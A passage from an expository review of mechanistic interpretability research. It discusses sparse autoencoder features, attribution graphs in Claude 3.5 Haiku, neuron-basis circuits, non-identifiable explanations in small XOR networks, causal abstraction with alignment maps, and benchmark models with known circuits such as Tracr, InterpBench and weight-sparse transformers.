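Because runs disagree, Paulo and Belrose suggest viewing an autoencoder's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" instead of a complete list of what the model uses. People can divide the space into categories in various ways, and divide those categories again. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When they tested how well a single latent predicts a property such as the sentiment of a review, the effect of size varied between datasets.

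On this view, "feature" is relative to an autoencoder and a purpose. "GPT-2 has a feature for Einstein" is shorthand for saying that a certain autoencoder has a latent useful for finding or changing mentions of Einstein. This can be true even if another autoencoder lacks that latent. This view fits the proposal by Williams and colleagues to judge a division of a network by the understanding, prediction and control it allows. Accepting it means giving up the plan of listing all of a model's features to show that the model is safe, because no single list would be complete.

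Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful to science if its parts are stable. They accept that latents from a single run are useful for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to rest on measured stability. The two positions are partly compatible. Autoencoders of different sizes could produce different decompositions that each recur reliably across seeds, as those from the GPT-2 autoencoders nearly did.

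The results of Korznikov and colleagues are a bigger problem for the pragmatic view. If a latent counts as a feature because it is useful, then latents with mostly random directions qualify almost as well as trained ones, at least on the standard tests. A defender of the view could accept this and say that many decompositions are about equally good. Otherwise, the defender needs a task on which trained latents clearly outperform the random baselines.

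## Attribution graphs and circuits in a substitute model

Learned units might be useful for tracing how a model reaches a particular answer, but the latents of a sparse autoencoder are awkward to use this way. They describe activations at one point in the model, and their effects on later points often pass through an MLP, where the nonlinear function makes the effect of one latent depend on the others. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by replacing the MLPs with a more interpretable network and tracing the computation there.

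### Building the substitute

The replacement parts come from a transcoder. It has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, so it imitates a step of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues call its units features. They think the word suits these units better than it suits an autoencoder's directions, because the units have a computational role.

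They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. For layer 3, the formulas are:

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃ × stream at layer 3)

predicted MLP output at layer 3 = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the activations of the units at layers 1, 2 and 3, E₃ holds the encoder weights, and D₁₃ holds the decoder weights from layer 1 to layer 3. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoders had 10 million units for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

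The rest of the method has five steps:

1. Replace the output of every MLP with the transcoder's prediction and leave the attention heads in place. The result is the replacement model.
2. Choose one prompt and run the original model on it. Add the difference between each real MLP output and its prediction as a fixed error term, and freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at their original values. This local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.
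3. Compute how strongly each active unit affects each later one. With so much frozen, a unit's input is a simple sum, and an earlier unit contributes its own activation times a fixed weight. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. Group similar nodes by hand into "supernodes" and name them.

In an invented example of steps 3 and 4, a unit for Dallas has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a unit for Texas, so it contributes 3 to the Texas unit's input. An error term adds 1, for a total of 4. The logit for "Austin" receives 2 from the Texas unit, 1 directly from the Dallas unit and 1 from another error term. To find a node's total influence, researchers rescale each node's inputs to add up to 1, multiply the rescaled values along each path and add the products.

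| Path to "Austin" | Influence |
|---|---|
| Dallas, directly | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Dallas, through Texas | 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375 |
| Second error term, directly | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| First error term, through Texas | 1/4 × 2/4 = 0.125 |

The Dallas unit accounts for 0.625 of the influence. The other 0.375 comes from error terms, which nobody can interpret. In real graphs, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so they group them.

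### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

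In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers first sorted the active units into groups. The "capital" group includes four units that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital". Another unit in the group also responds to questions about state capitals, including a question in Chinese about the province of Guangdong, and another responds to words for "capital" in several languages. These units represent slightly different things, but the researchers judged that they do the same job on this prompt.

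In the simplified graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which promotes "say Austin". Separately, "capital" activates "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps, alongside some shortcut reasoning.

The researchers tested this in the original model by setting groups of units to negative multiples of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to give completions that were not capitals.

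They also built a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a "California" group where the "Texas" group had been. When they inhibited the Texas units on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, though those where the new place was not a US state needed a stronger intervention.

### Do the interventions check the grouping?

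The individual units and their edges come from a fixed calculation. The boxes in the simplified graph, their names and the apparent short chain of reasoning depend on how the researchers grouped the units. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

Some of the interventions were almost certain to succeed because the researchers hold attention fixed and apply the change over a range of layers. Within that range, the direct effect of one unit on another follows from the same weights that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say that such effects come "for free". The drop in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" may therefore partly repeat the calculation behind the graph. Effects further along the chain do test the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. By that standard, the answer "Sacramento"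 is the best evidence in the case, because a purely memorised link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect it.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they did not adjust the groups to fit the results. But they intervened on whole groups. If two units in the "Texas" group produced the entire effect, the model could still answer "Sacramento". The experiment shows that the group contains enough units to produce the effect, but it doesn't show that every unit belongs there or that a different grouping would have done worse. Testing these claims would require splitting the groups or intervening on different groups drawn from the same graph.

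Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of intervention strength as somewhat ad hoc, and they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They did not measure whether the highlighted groups are enough to produce the answer, because the simplified graphs leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

The labels given to units can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 two-digit additions and saw exactly when each unit was active, which revealed mistakes in labels they had based on examples of text. For instance, they had labeled one unit as responding to sums that end in 5, but it responded to adding a number that ends in 6 and one that ends in 9. They expect worse mistakes on subjects like refusal, where no complete list of cases exists.

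### How closely the substitute matches

The local replacement model always reproduces the original model's output on the prompt it was built for, because the error terms correct any difference, so this match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Without the error terms, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 units active per token.

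To compare mechanisms, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every unit in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later units. The influence in the graph and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of units identically. In another test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they became less similar over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLPs better but showed signs of doing slightly worse on this test, which suggests that imitating the outputs more accurately does not always mean imitating the mechanism more accurately.

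The cross-layer design can also hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, contained a chain of seven steps through units for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged these steps into units at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is inaccurate if the original model builds up the signal layer by layer.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their published cases as successes. The two papers name several reasons for failure:

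- Frozen attention. On a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out why the model attended there, which is the part that induction heads explain.
- Error terms. On a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace why the model refused.
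- Inactive units. A unit may matter because something suppressed it, but the graphs normally show only active ones.
- Units that are too narrow. Twelve prompts all led Claude 3.5 Haiku to say "during", but no single unit was active on all of them.

### A change in what "circuit" means

An attribution graph is some distance from what Olah and colleagues called a circuit in 2020.

| Circuit | Nodes | Edges | Covers |
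|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors, 2020 | Neurons or directions in the model | The model's own weights | All inputs |
| Indirect objects, 2022 | Attention heads in the model | Effects measured by patching | One task |
| Attribution graph, 2025 | Transcoder units, error terms, tokens and outputs | Effects in the local replacement model | One prompt |

Ameisen and colleagues note that the literature uses "circuit" in many senses. Their long-term goal is a graph whose units and connections people can interpret on every input, and they say their own graphs fall short because each is valid only locally. They also examined the weights between transcoder units across all inputs. Many of the strongest connections were hard to interpret. Some linked units that were never active together, so these probably play no part in what the model does.

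Others use "circuit" more freely. The documentation for *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the method, describes its output as a "full circuit / attribution graph". Barez and colleagues include replacement models among the ways to discover circuits. This usage makes claims about circuits harder to assess, because an attribution graph can describe the substitute correctly and still be wrong about the original model. The claim about the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 doesn't have this problem, since it describes GPT-2 directly.

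### Circuits in the model's own neurons

The case for a substitute model rests on the belief that a language model's neurons are too polysemantic to serve as nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenged this. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes its neurons' contributions together. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for scoring the neurons closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of that preference.

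The team then repeated the Dallas case in the chat version of the same model. Their software selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups matching those of Lindsey and colleagues. Steering each group changed the model's answer in the expected way, except for the "state" group. A single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

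The match between the groups is partly a result of how Arora and colleagues chose them, though they call it striking because the model and the units are both different. They knew the six categories in advance and used the neurons' descriptions to select fewer than a tenth of them. Going by those descriptions, the two neurons in the "Dallas" group respond mainly to Houston and to various places in Texas, so they could just as well have gone into the "Texas" group. Arora and colleagues also chose a steering strength for each group. The single neuron is stronger evidence, because its effect doesn't depend on any grouping.

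Arora and colleagues still use a kind of substitute when they score the neurons, because they replace the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations and freeze the attention patterns. But they don't need a second network with its own units, their method has no error terms, and they run the final tests on the original model. A learned substitute therefore seems unnecessary, at least for tasks like these.

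Ameisen and colleagues reported that transcoders clearly outperform neurons, but their comparison switched off all weakly active neurons. Arora and colleagues object that this did not test neurons with the same tracing method. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) suggests that which does better depends on the measure. When the researchers kept only the most active neurons and trained a simple linear correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. Transcoders were also much better at representing specific two-word phrases. In 76% of cases, the best transcoder unit fired on the right phrase in its strongest example, while neurons almost never did.

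Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder units are close copies of single neurons. Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these copies accounted for roughly half of all unit activity in the later layers. They were the units most likely to reappear when training started from another seed. In a transcoder with 32,000 units, 78% of the units that recurred were copies of neurons. The paper suggests that these copies may be the only consistent structure transcoders learn from the MLP. That is doubtful for large transcoders, because in one with a million units the share was 48%, so about half of the units that recurred did not match any single neuron.

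## Small networks that admit many explanations

When two methods find different circuits for the same behaviour, one method may be inaccurate, and a better one might find the right circuit. Or several explanations may meet the field's standards equally well. Researchers can't easily tell which is true of a language model, because nobody can list all the candidate explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this problem by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively.

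Méloux and colleagues borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together allow only one value for it. For example, if we know only that two numbers add up to 5, the individual numbers are not identifiable. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

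### Counting the explanations of XOR

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates. NAND is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and NOR is 1 only if both inputs are 0, so XOR is 1 when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0.

The team tried both of the strategies that researchers use to explain networks:

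- Find the circuit, then interpret it. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each neuron in these circuits, they listed the logic gates whose values matched its activations, with a cut-off separating 0 from 1.
- Choose the algorithm, then locate it. They took a logical formula for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate values, testing each placement by patching.

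Starting from circuits, they found 85 that worked perfectly, with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect placements, with some for each formula. One formula computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, while the other computes whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. The two formulas therefore imply different intermediate steps in the network's computation.

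Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

Training a network to compute several gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations. Large models perform many tasks, so they may have fewer explanations for each than their size suggests. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

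The totals overstate the number of real rivals among these explanations, though some do differ substantially. In another XOR network, the team tested 56 formulas and found placements for four. Two of the four, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are the same formula in different words. Some interpretations of a circuit differ only in how a gate would treat a combination of values that no input produces.

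### Two readings of the same neurons

In that second network, one circuit of five neurons has 24 interpretations. Some assign NAND to one neuron and NOR to another, while others swap the two gates. An invented network with rounder numbers has the same ambiguity. It has two hidden neurons, P and Q, and computes 3Q − 2P. The answer counts as 1 if that value is above 0.5 and as 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | P | Q | NAND at P, NOR at Q | NOR at P, NAND at Q | Answer |
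|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

We can read a neuron as NAND by counting any activation above 0.5 as 1, or as NOR by raising the cut-off to 1.5. Both readings assign the correct gate values on every input, and in both the answer is 1 exactly when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0. Both therefore pass the circuit-first tests, although they give each neuron a different function. The ambiguity arises because each neuron distinguishes three cases (no ones, one or two), so a single cut-off can go in either of two places.

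### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction sets a higher standard. It says that a high-level algorithm describes a network if matching interventions on both give matching results. Suppose the algorithm A has an intermediate variable v, and someone claims that the neurons V in the network N hold its value. For all inputs b and s, the following must be true:

A(b, with v set to its value on s) = N(b, with V set to its values on s)

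The right-hand side is ordinary patching, and the left-hand side applies the same operation to the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs (b, s) for which the two sides agree.

In the invented network, let b be the input (0, 1) and s the input (1, 1). Patching P's value from s into the run on b changes P from 1 to 0 and leaves Q at 1, so the network computes 3 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 3 and outputs 1. If P is read as NAND, the patch changes NAND from 1 to 0 and the algorithm outputs 0, which does not match the network. If P is read as NOR, its value is 0 on both inputs, so the algorithm still outputs 1, which matches. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, the reading with NOR at P has an IIA of 100% for both gates, while the reading with NAND at P has an IIA of only 37.5%.

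The real network seems to behave similarly. Among the placements that passed the patching test, Méloux and colleagues list one that matches the reading with NOR at P, but none that matches the reading with NAND at P. But they also list a rival placement that keeps NAND in the same neuron and moves the other gate to a third neuron.

A second algorithm also passes for the invented network. It counts the ones in the input and answers 1 if the count is exactly one. Let P and Q together hold the count. Patching both neurons makes the network answer as it would on s, and setting the count to its value on s makes the algorithm do the same. The IIA is again 100%, but this explanation contains neither NAND nor NOR.

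### Aligning almost any algorithm

Researchers usually allow a variable to be spread across neurons. They convert a layer's activations into new coordinates using a reversible function called an alignment map, patch some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations, in keeping with the linear representation hypothesis, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without this restriction.

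They proved that any algorithm for a task then has a perfect alignment with any network, as long as the patched values are ones that the inputs can produce and the following assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
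4. The algorithm's steps fit into the layers in the right order, with a neuron for each variable and a spare one in every layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable but acknowledge that the second and third can fail. The invented network shows why the second assumption matters. One algorithm stores the first input and then compares it with the second input. No alignment map can find this algorithm in P and Q, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give P = 1 and Q = 1, so their values don't show which input was 1.

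Suppose that (1, 0) gives P = 1.01 instead. The network then computes 0.98 rather than 1 and still answers correctly. But each input now has its own activations, so a flexible map can convert them into the input that produced them. To patch the stored first input from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1), we change the coordinates from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and convert them back into activations. This gives P = 0 and Q = 0, and the network answers 0, as the algorithm requires. The same procedure works for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100% and the stored first input seems to control the network, even though the network barely uses the small difference in P that lets the map recover it.

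Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training could find such maps in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. The proposed algorithm records which of the two names appears twice and outputs the other. The flexible maps were small reversible neural networks.

Models with random weights cannot do this task, yet the flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on them at every model size. The maps also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases because its last assumption fails. The results suggest that a high IIA can come from what the map has learned rather than from what the model does.

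Two other results limit this conclusion. The IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data, so the maps had apparently learned something specific to the training names. In a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, no map did better than about 50% for an algorithm that stores the first vector. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small. A perfect map may exist even if training can't find it.

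### Terms that depend on the permitted form

Causal abstraction can still test an explanation, but the result means little unless researchers also say which maps they allow. In the invented network with P = 1.01, "the first input" is a feature if any reversible map is allowed, but not if features must be single neurons or directions, even though the network and its activations are the same in each case.

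What counts as a circuit similarly depends on which parts are allowed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were consistent across inputs within a task, but circuits for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied from input to input. A researcher who wants a circuit that is stable across inputs and specific to a task might not find one with either kind of part.

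Many papers nevertheless describe discovering "the circuit" for a behaviour. Méloux and colleagues list examples, including the work on curve detectors and indirect objects. Joshi and colleagues object that such experiments show only that a circuit with the right effect exists, not that it is the only one.

### Restricting the maps

One response is to allow only certain kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the model represents the relevant features linearly. In the XOR example, this rules out the algorithm that stores the first input. The activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0) are only 0.01 apart, and a rotation preserves distances, so patching any rotated coordinate from one to the other moves the activations by at most 0.01. The network still outputs 1 where the algorithm requires 0.

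The restriction to linear maps does not help to choose between NAND at P and NOR at P, because both readings already use single neurons, which is stricter than using rotations. The restriction also needs independent support, because results from linear maps, like those from sparse autoencoders, cannot confirm the linearity that the method assumes. Sutter and colleagues found that the IIA of linear maps followed the largest Pythia model's progress on the task more closely than the IIA of flexible maps did. They therefore lean towards the linear view, but say they cannot formally justify the inference.

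### Adding further criteria

Preferring the simplest explanation would not decide between the two readings of P and Q, because they use the same neurons and the same gates. The counting algorithm has one variable instead of two, but that variable takes three values and occupies both neurons, so whether it is simpler depends on how one measures simplicity. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

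Patching distinguished the two readings, so a more demanding causal test can succeed where simplicity fails. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends limiting which explanations are allowed when the evidence is too thin to separate the candidates, and using more targeted interventions when the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. The XOR example does not fit this division neatly, because the evidence from ordinary inputs was too thin, yet an intervention resolved the ambiguity.

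Another criterion is that an alignment should work on inputs that weren't used to find it. This would count against the maps that failed on new names. It cannot help with the invented network, which has only four possible inputs and so none to hold back.

### Reporting the whole class

Researchers can describe what all the remaining candidates have in common instead of choosing one. Joshi and colleagues call the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart an equivalence class. For the invented network, ordinary inputs leave both readings of P and Q in the class, along with the counting algorithm. All three are compatible with the statement that P and Q each distinguish between zero, one and two ones, so that statement is identifiable even though the assignment of gates is not. Patching then removes the reading with NAND at P from the class.

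Listing 910,000 explanations is not informative, so the value of the class depends on how much its members share. Studies of language models disagree about how much alternative circuits have in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. How common alternatives are may also depend on the question the model is answering. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

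Reporting only one circuit loses little information if the circuits are interchangeable. If they are not, readers may draw conclusions from that circuit that another, equally well-supported one would contradict.

### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that there be a single explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it serves its purpose. Paulo and Belrose take the same view of autoencoder latents.

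Both readings of P and Q predict the XOR network's answers perfectly, but they differ in how to make the network answer 1 on the input (0, 0) by changing one neuron to a value it takes on another input. Under the reading with NAND at P, the change is to turn NOR off by lowering Q from 2 to 1. The network then computes 3 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −3 and still answers 0. Under the reading with NOR at P, the change is to lower P from 3 to 1, which gives 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4 and the desired answer.

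Joshi and colleagues object to judging explanations only by their usefulness because of this kind of failure. Success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. Predicting the four answers does not rule out the reading with NAND at P, which fails when someone uses it to control the network.

The reading with NOR at P and the counting algorithm can coexist more easily because they are useful for different tasks. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the right subspace, while editing its knowledge requires identifying the individual elements within that subspace. Similarly, an engineer who can replace the whole hidden layer needs to know only that it holds the count, but one who can change a single neuron has to know which gate is at P.

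## Models built or trained to have known parts

Méloux and colleagues could count rival explanations only because their networks were tiny. Other researchers decide in advance what some of a network's parts will do, as Cammarata and colleagues did when they set the weights of curve detectors by hand. They can then test a method on a network where they already know what those parts do, though the method may not work as well on an ordinary model.

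### A program compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a language with two kinds of instruction. One kind works on each token separately, as an MLP does. The other selects some positions and averages a value over them, as an attention head does.

Their main example is the program that Miller and colleagues used in their study of ablation, which reports what share of the characters so far are x's. It has two variables:

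- is_x is 1 if the current character is x, and 0 otherwise.
- frac_prevs is the average of is_x over the current position and all earlier ones.

On the text "xacx", they take these values:

| Character | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr converts the program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
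3. Translate each operation into an MLP or an attention block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers.
5. Reserve a separate part of the residual stream for each variable, at right angles to all the others.
6. Write out the weights.

The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. An MLP computes is_x, and an attention head in the next layer averages it. On the last character of "xacx", the head gives each of the four positions a weight of 1/4 and writes (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 1/2 into the frac_prevs dimension.

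The word "feature" has a clear meaning in this model because a single known dimension represents the feature, no other variable uses that dimension, and the programmer chose what it represents. The meaning of "circuit" is less clear, even in this model. Miller and colleagues found that whether one of the model's connections belongs to the circuit depends on the kind of ablation.

Tracr models also look very unlike ordinary ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all other weights fixed. The compressed models dropped features unnecessary for the task and stored less important ones in superposition, as the toy network of Elhage and colleagues did. But compression doesn't change the model's structure,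 so components that were entirely zero stay that way.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 small transformers that were trained, rather than compiled, to implement known circuits. Of these, 85 are based on Tracr programs and one is based on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2.

The starting point was an existing method that turns the test for causal abstraction into a training goal. Researchers choose which attention head or MLP should carry out each step of a program. During training, they replace the value of a step with its value on another input, make the matching replacement in the network, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.

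This method never intervenes on components that have no counterpart in the program. Suppose a network computes 3x + 2 by adding three nodes. The first, which the researchers assigned to compute this value, holds 3x + 2, the second holds x, and the third holds −x. On the input 1, the network gives 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Replacing the first node's value with its value on the input 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, the right answer for 4, so the network passes the test. But making the same replacement in the second node alone gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so a node outside the supposed circuit can change the output.

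Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues added a second penalty to prevent this, applied whenever intervening on the unassigned components changed the network's output. They trained their 16 main models until they passed the tests for both kinds of intervention on every validation example. In models trained without the second penalty, many components outside the circuit still affected the output.

The circuits in these models are only partly known. A component outside the circuit can still add a constant, which swapping does not change. When Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues tested the finished models, only components in the circuit mattered under mean ablation, but others also mattered under zero ablation. They accept that the circuits may therefore not be "entirely true", though they add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Training also fixes which component performs each step,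 but not how. In the indirect-object model, each step is assigned a whole layer, without specifying which directions inside that layer carry the information.

### How circuit-finding methods scored

The team used the 16 main models to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC tests which connections matter by intervening on them. Subnetwork probing, which has one version for nodes and one for connections, learns which parts it can switch off. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly. A refined version uses integrated gradients, which combine gradients from several points between two inputs.

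Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random connection from outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. ACDC scored significantly higher than both the edge and node versions of subnetwork probing, and higher than plain edge attribution patching, which did poorly. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen score from the node version about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004).

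An earlier comparison found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand. Those circuits were uncertain, so a method could score worse for finding the correct circuit. InterpBench tested both methods on models built to have known circuits, which revealed a difference that the earlier comparison had missed.

ACDC and the version with integrated gradients did not differ significantly, but a test on 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference. The team's conclusion that the two are equally good on these tasks is therefore too strong.

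The ranking may also reflect how the team built the models. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until the models passed every test. Small gradients would put methods that rely on them at a disadvantage, for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary models. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because the version with integrated gradients also relies on gradients and did well.

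### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) let the network learn its own circuits but allowed it very few connections. A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many others. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and, after every training step, kept the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the others to zero. For example, if half the weights are kept, a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2 becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. They gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also let only about a quarter of the activations be nonzero at each point.

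The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to recall whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest group of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer) with all other nodes held at their average values.

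Each of these nodes is a single neuron, or a single channel of an attention head or the residual stream, so they are much smaller than the attention heads in the circuit for indirect objects. Each edge is one nonzero weight. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models without the restriction) that predict text about equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so its parts were necessary as well as sufficient.

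The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark the model predicts. This is close to what Olah and colleagues called a circuit in 2020, with the model's own weights as edges, although it explains one task rather than all inputs.

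A second circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. If this description is correct, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because the average falls as the list gets longer. One opening bracket among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The complete model did fail on long nested lists. The team could also make it add a second closing bracket to a flat list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

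### The price of readable circuits

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

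The circuits are also less separate from the rest of the network than their size suggests. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges, and the task uses 9 of them. The corresponding components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and the team left out further components with another 1,217. To simplify that circuit, they merged some nodes that seemed redundant and rescaled others. They caution that this can hide superposition, but think it did not here. They interpreted only three tasks by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple.

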